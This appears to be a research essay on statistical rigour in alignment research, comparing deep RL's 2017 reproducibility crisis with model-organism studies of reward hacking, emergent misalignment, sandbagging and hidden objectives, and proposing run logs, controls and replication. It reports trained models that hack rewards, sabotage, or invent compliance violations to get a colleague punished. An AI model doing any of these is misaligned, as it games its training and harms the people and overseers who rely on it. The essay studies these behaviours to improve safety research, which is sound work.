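Tuning works differently in the two fields. In 2017, deep RL researchers often tuned their new algorithm and neglected the baseline. In a model organism experiment, the control usually gets the same settings as the model that can hack, and researchers tune the strength of the trait. Golechha and colleagues tried hints that ranged from subtle suggestions to full code, and kept a detailed description in English because it led to hacking most consistently. This is a sensible way to build an organism, but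 settings chosen for a large effect will usually show a smaller one on new seeds. The 2017 problem returns when researchers compare mitigations, if they spend weeks tuning a new one but copy the inoculation prompt they compare it with from another paper.

The parallel is closest in how researchers select runs. The most misaligned run makes the best example, just as the run with the highest return made the best learning curve. Researchers in both fields have reported their top runs separately.

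### What one run can establish

None of this is a problem for a researcher who only wants to show that something can happen. Picking the best runs gives a misleading picture of how an algorithm usually performs, but it is a good way to find out what a training recipe can do. If a developer believes that training on hackable tasks cannot produce sabotage, one model trained this way that commits sabotage proves the developer wrong, however many runs it took to find. Security testers similarly try thousands of inputs to find one that crashes a program, and the crash reveals a flaw even if most inputs are harmless.

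This objection is correct and covers much of the literature, but it has conditions. Besides checking the original model and the grading, researchers have to make sure that they did not simply ask for the behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) discusses a study of sandbagging in which the prompt told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions. The models did so, but they may only have been following instructions.

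A result found through a long search also needs a retest, because test results are noisy. Suppose a team tests 50 checkpoints of a harmless model 100 times each, and the grader wrongly flags 2 percent of answers. There is a 54 percent chance that at least one checkpoint will show a misalignment rate of 6 percent or more. A rate of 65 percent is far too high to arise this way. Testing the chosen checkpoint again on new samples corrects for such chance results and requires no training.

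An existence claim that meets these conditions shows that a particular recipe can produce a particular behaviour in a particular model. That is enough to justify adding a test before release or building a monitor. It can also give other researchers something to study, as happened when Sheshadri and colleagues released a single model with a hidden objective. But the claim doesn't show how likely the behaviour is when a developer uses a similar recipe.

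Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the same institute as Golechha's team, are more sceptical of isolated cases. They compare research on scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, but nobody had worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded another chimpanzee, Nim, systematically and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting his signs, and funding for the field collapsed.

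Summerfield and colleagues dispute the argument that anecdotes are enough when the worst case is what matters. They give the example of a tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out. One bad call could be cheating or a mistake, and only a pattern can show which. They are right that a pattern is needed to establish a tendency. But if a model invents a compliance violation even once to get a colleague punished, that is enough to show it can produce that behaviour, whether or not it has a stable tendency to do so.

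The ape-language precedent also suggests a different remedy from the deep RL one. Terrace damaged the field by studying just one animal, recording everything and looking for a simpler explanation. In deep RL, even careful examination of a single run could not reveal the problems with seeds. Alignment researchers should probably start by closely examining one model, because this takes fewer resources than replication and can show that there is no effect to replicate.

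### What takes several runs

Few papers claim only that a trait can arise. MacDiarmid and colleagues also concluded that learning to hack caused the broader misalignment and that inoculation prompting prevented it, and the second finding is the one a developer would act on. Claims about how often a trait arises, what causes it or which mitigation works are comparative, except for a simple estimate of frequency, which needs repeated runs for the same reason comparisons do. The lessons of 2017 apply to all of these claims, even when the same paper also makes a sound existence claim.

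Two short calculations show how little a few runs can settle. Suppose a team trains five models and none becomes misaligned. If the true share of misaligned runs is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)⁵. This chance falls to 5 percent when p is 0.45, so five clean runs are compatible with a recipe that goes wrong up to 45 percent of the time. For n clean runs, the 95 percent upper bound is:

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

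The permutation test that Jose and Stastny used cannot produce a two-sided p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05 when each of two conditions has only three runs. There are 20 ways to assign the condition labels to the six runs. Even if every run in one condition scores higher than every run in the other, the reverse labelling gives an equally large gap, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10.

| Runs per condition | Highest plausible rate after no misaligned runs | Smallest possible p-value |
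|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1 |
| 3 | 63% | 0.10 |
| 4 | 53% | 0.029 |
| 5 | 45% | 0.008 |
| 10 | 26% | 0.00001 |

A t-test can give a smaller p-value with three runs, but only because it assumes the scores are normally distributed. Three runs are too few to check that assumption, and deep RL scores often violated it because some runs learned and others never started to. Five runs per condition are enough to show a clear difference in a single comparison. They can also be enough after a standard correction for six comparisons, which lowers the threshold to 0.0083, but not for seven.

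The first column of results matters most for mitigations. Jose and Stastny trained five models per condition with inoculation prompts, and on average these models resembled ones that had never learned to hack. Even if all five models in a condition count as clean, inoculation could still fail in up to 45 percent of runs. Bringing that upper bound below 10 percent would take 29 clean runs, and bringing it below 5 percent would take 59. A company that trains and releases one large model needs to know this failure rate, because its single run could fail even if the average over many runs looks good.

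The number of runs needed to compare averages depends on the size of the effect. The two Olmo-7B runs imply a standard deviation of about 18 points in the rate of framing a colleague, although an estimate from two runs is very rough. With that much variation, a team would need about nine runs per condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a mitigation that halves the rate from 52 to 26 percent. But many effects in alignment research are much larger than the ones deep RL researchers argued over. When hacking rises from almost nothing to nearly 100 percent in run after run, researchers don't need a hundred seeds to establish the effect.

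### Problems that deep RL did not have

In 2017 Henderson and colleagues could download competing programs and run them to compare the results, but outsiders can't do this with an experiment on Claude. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that disclosure is weakest where the consequences are greatest. Researchers can usually rerun an ordinary image-recognition experiment, but a company may conclude that its model poses little risk without giving a method others could follow. Even with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026 with a technical report and outside evaluations, key sections of the risk report remained redacted.

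The cost of repeating training runs varies more from study to study. Jose and Stastny could repeat their runs because each was short, but a company that studies its full production training is unlikely to repeat it five times just to get an error bar.

Alignment scores are also less reliable. A simulator calculates a Hopper's return by a fixed formula, while a misalignment rate usually depends on another language model's ratings. Commonly, a judge model rates each answer from 0 to 100, and answers below a chosen threshold count as misaligned. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), changing the threshold changed the measured rates, but the difference between the rates before and after finetuning persisted across four models and three tasks. A comparison within one study can therefore be sound even when its percentages are hard to compare with another study's.

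Deep RL researchers at least had shared benchmark tasks, such as Hopper. Research on emergent misalignment has had no equivalent, and many studies use about fifty questions or fewer, sometimes fewer than ten. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tried to supply one in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. Their benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy. It uses two judge models from different developers, excludes questions close to the training topic and measures whether the model has simply become less capable. The team finetuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and found that models with the same overall misalignment rate could misbehave in quite different ways.

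However, they trained each combination with only one seed. Two runs of the same recipe might also have the same overall rate but different patterns of behaviour, so some of the differences between individual models could be due to chance. Including controls, the project already involved about 200 finetuned models, and using five seeds for each would have required about 1,000. Deep RL researchers faced the same choice between more tasks and more seeds, and usually chose more tasks. The breadth still helps with some questions, because if a dataset has a similar effect on all eight models, those models serve as rough replications of one another.

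### Reforms that need little or no extra training

Deep RL's history suggests that reforms will last if they require little extra work or computing. Researchers started releasing code and using an accepted kind of confidence interval, but they mostly didn't run more seeds, which would have multiplied the computing bill.

A list of every run launched would address run selection, and it takes almost no work if the team keeps logs. It needs one line per run with the seed, the settings, whether the model learned the trait, the checkpoint tested, the score and any reason for excluding the run. The list should specify that "run" means a training run, which Pineau's checklist did not. Teams may object that every project includes dozens of crashed and exploratory runs, so a workable rule would be to list every run launched after the settings were final and just count the earlier ones.

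Tan and colleagues come close by listing all 15 RL models, though they don't count the ones that failed their minimum test. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a study of reward hacking small enough to run without a graphics processor, is a good example of disclosure. It reports that one condition ended up with more runs than planned after an attempt to increase the number for every condition, and it uses at most ten seeds per condition, whatever the results. A researcher who instead adds seeds only where a result looks promising, and stops once it becomes significant, will get false positives more often than the test is supposed to allow.

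Such lists will matter more as AI agents take over experiments. In August 2026 Anthropic described automated researchers, built with Claude Opus 4.8, that look for ways to fix one alignment failure at a time. Each agent proposes a method, trains a model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and repeats this many times to improve its scores on safety benchmarks. Comparing two conditions with five runs each takes five hours of computing. But if an agent tries 100 methods that do nothing, the luckiest will typically score about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. The top-scoring method therefore needs a test on new seeds, as Eimer and colleagues recommended for hyperparameters in deep RL.

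Run-level intervals also require no new training, but they make results look less impressive because they are usually much wider than pooled intervals. If deep RL is a guide, more papers will report them without increasing the number of runs, so papers will probably report their uncertainty more honestly but not reduce it. Jose and Stastny already provide such intervals in an appendix. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) states the principle clearly, treating the training run as the unit of replication and all checkpoints from one run as repeated measurements of that run. It also identifies the results that come from a single run.

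*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tests seven methods of training models to be more consistent, with 20 to 27 runs of each on a model organism of emergent misalignment, and counts the runs in which misalignment fell. Two methods each reduced misalignment in 19 of 20 runs. If a method were equally likely to help or harm, a result that lopsided would occur about four times in 100,000. Another method reduced it in 21 of 27 runs (p = 0.006), which passes the usual threshold but not the study's threshold of 0.0018, which is stricter because the study makes 28 comparisons. With five runs per method, no method could have passed either threshold, because even five results in the same direction give a p-value of 0.06.

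Using a fixed rule to choose which checkpoint to score also requires no extra resources, provided the team chooses the rule before it sees the misalignment scores. Without a common rule, the choice of what to score can decide a comparison, as it did between CURL and DER on Atari. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI already use such rules, as do Jose and Stastny. Golechha and colleagues' controls have no hacking peak from which to choose a checkpoint, but the team could test each control after the same number of training steps as the model that hacked.

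### Reforms that need more training

A control trained without the hack shows whether the cheating or the rest of the training changed the model, but it roughly doubles the amount of training. Golechha's team includes such controls, as do Jose and Stastny. Domingues and colleagues trained matched controls on harmless answers to the same prompts for 12 of their 13 datasets.

Deep RL researchers often neglected their baselines, so alignment teams are likely to save money on control runs, but this makes the comparison less precise. If results from hacking runs and control runs both have standard deviation s, the difference between their means has a standard error of 0.71s with four runs of each. With seven hacking runs and one control, it is 1.07s, which is worse than with two runs of each. The control also needs the same settings as the hacking runs. In their experiments with hacks described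 in the prompt, Golechha and colleagues trained the control with a KL penalty of 0.02 but compared it with hacking models trained at 0, 0.005 and 0.02. Some of the difference at 0 and 0.005 could come from the weaker penalty.

Using the same seed for both conditions doesn't rule out training randomness as the cause of a difference between them. Domingues and colleagues write that it does for their models and controls, but the two models in each pair learn from different answers, so the same random numbers can affect them differently. Even a shared starting point did little to make Bjorck and colleagues' paired deep RL runs more alike. Finetuning on a fixed dataset is probably more stable, but measuring how much would require repeated pairs of runs.

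Of the reforms, ablating training details requires the most training runs. Testing every combination of four details takes 16 conditions, or 80 runs with five seeds each. Changing one detail at a time from the standard recipe takes 25 runs but misses interactions, like the one between PPO's step and the code-level optimizations on Humanoid. In deep RL, Engstrom and colleagues' experiments overturned the accepted explanation for PPO's success, and simpler ablations later became more common. In work on model organisms, the nearest equivalent is the tests of the KL penalty.

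Jordan and colleagues calculated that typical benchmark studies would need at least 20 to 50 times more computation to run enough seeds for reliable intervals. They proposed that researchers instead study how a method works in settings small enough for many runs. *Wrong the Same Way* does this for reward hacking. It varies how universal a hack is together with the hack's false-positive rate, and uses ten seeds in its main comparisons. An explanation found in such a small system may not hold for a large language model, but the owners of large models can then test one specific thing instead of sixteen.

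### Rebuilding closed experiments

Outsiders can check a closed experiment only by rebuilding it with open models. Three teams have done so for Anthropic's reward hacking experiment, but the deep RL record suggests such efforts will be rare, because researchers get little credit for them.

Some people therefore want to fund replication directly. zroe1, a student who posts on the web forum LessWrong, reported trouble reproducing several well-received AI safety papers, including one whose results depended on a very specific evaluation setup. The post doesn't name the papers, so readers can't check this. zroe1 estimated that a junior researcher could assess a paper in 10 to 25 hours and that a small team could cover most of the important ones for about $200,000 a year. That seems optimistic for RL. Gundersen and colleagues allowed up to 40 hours a paper and still failed to reproduce half. Computing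 for an ambitious replication could also cost thousands of dollars, according to *Principles for Meta Science and AI Safety Replications*, a proposal for a dedicated team.

In comments on the proposal, one reader doubted that replication was neglected and asked for a recent case in which an early replication would have saved other researchers' effort. The proposal's author cited a paper on adversarial training by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, but Redwood's researchers had themselves acknowledged that parts of their first account were misleading. Another reader thought AI companies probably replicate useful techniques before adopting them. The author replied that such work, if it happens, stays private.

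The rebuilds of Anthropic's experiment are a better answer to the first critic because they showed that the effect depends heavily on the model, which matters to anyone who planned to study it in GPT-OSS. More practically, a commenter on zroe1's post asked whether zroe1 had contacted the original researchers about missing details. Edward Raff's 2019 study supports doing so, since Raff reproduced papers far more often when the original researchers helped.

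Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure at NeurIPS for experiments that nobody can rebuild. Researchers would normally release everything needed to rerun the evaluation. If that were dangerous, a confidential panel would examine the material instead. If even the panel could not see it, the paper could mention the result but not use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release. Weakening the claim is a better response to secrecy than rejecting the paper or trusting it. But panels need time to examine the material, and NeurIPS reviewers in 2019 often didn't look at the code they had.

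Vishwarupe and colleagues list materials for different types of claim, including prompts, grading rules and training configurations, but not the number of training runs. A panel could approve all these materials and still not know whether a second run would give the same result. This is also the easiest gap for a company to fill. Anthropic could publish the number of runs behind each result, and every run's score, without revealing Claude's weights or its training tasks.

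### Publishing results that show nothing

Unpublished failures affect the whole literature the way unreported runs affect a single paper. The training has already happened, so publishing a failure takes only the time to write it up. Deep RL conferences reward new methods, so researchers in that field have little encouragement to publish failures. Alignment researchers have an advantage because they often publish in blog posts, as Yudelson and Ivanov did with their negative result and EleutherAI did with its account of models that were slow to learn to hack.

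A null result is useful only if readers know how many runs there were and whether the models learned to hack at all, since a model that never hacked can't show what hacking leads to. Readers also need evidence that the tests would have caught misalignment, which Yudelson and Ivanov got from their models trained on insecure code. One clean run rules out only failure rates above 95 percent. But if ten teams each published one clean run of the same recipe on the same model, readers could put the rate below 26 percent.
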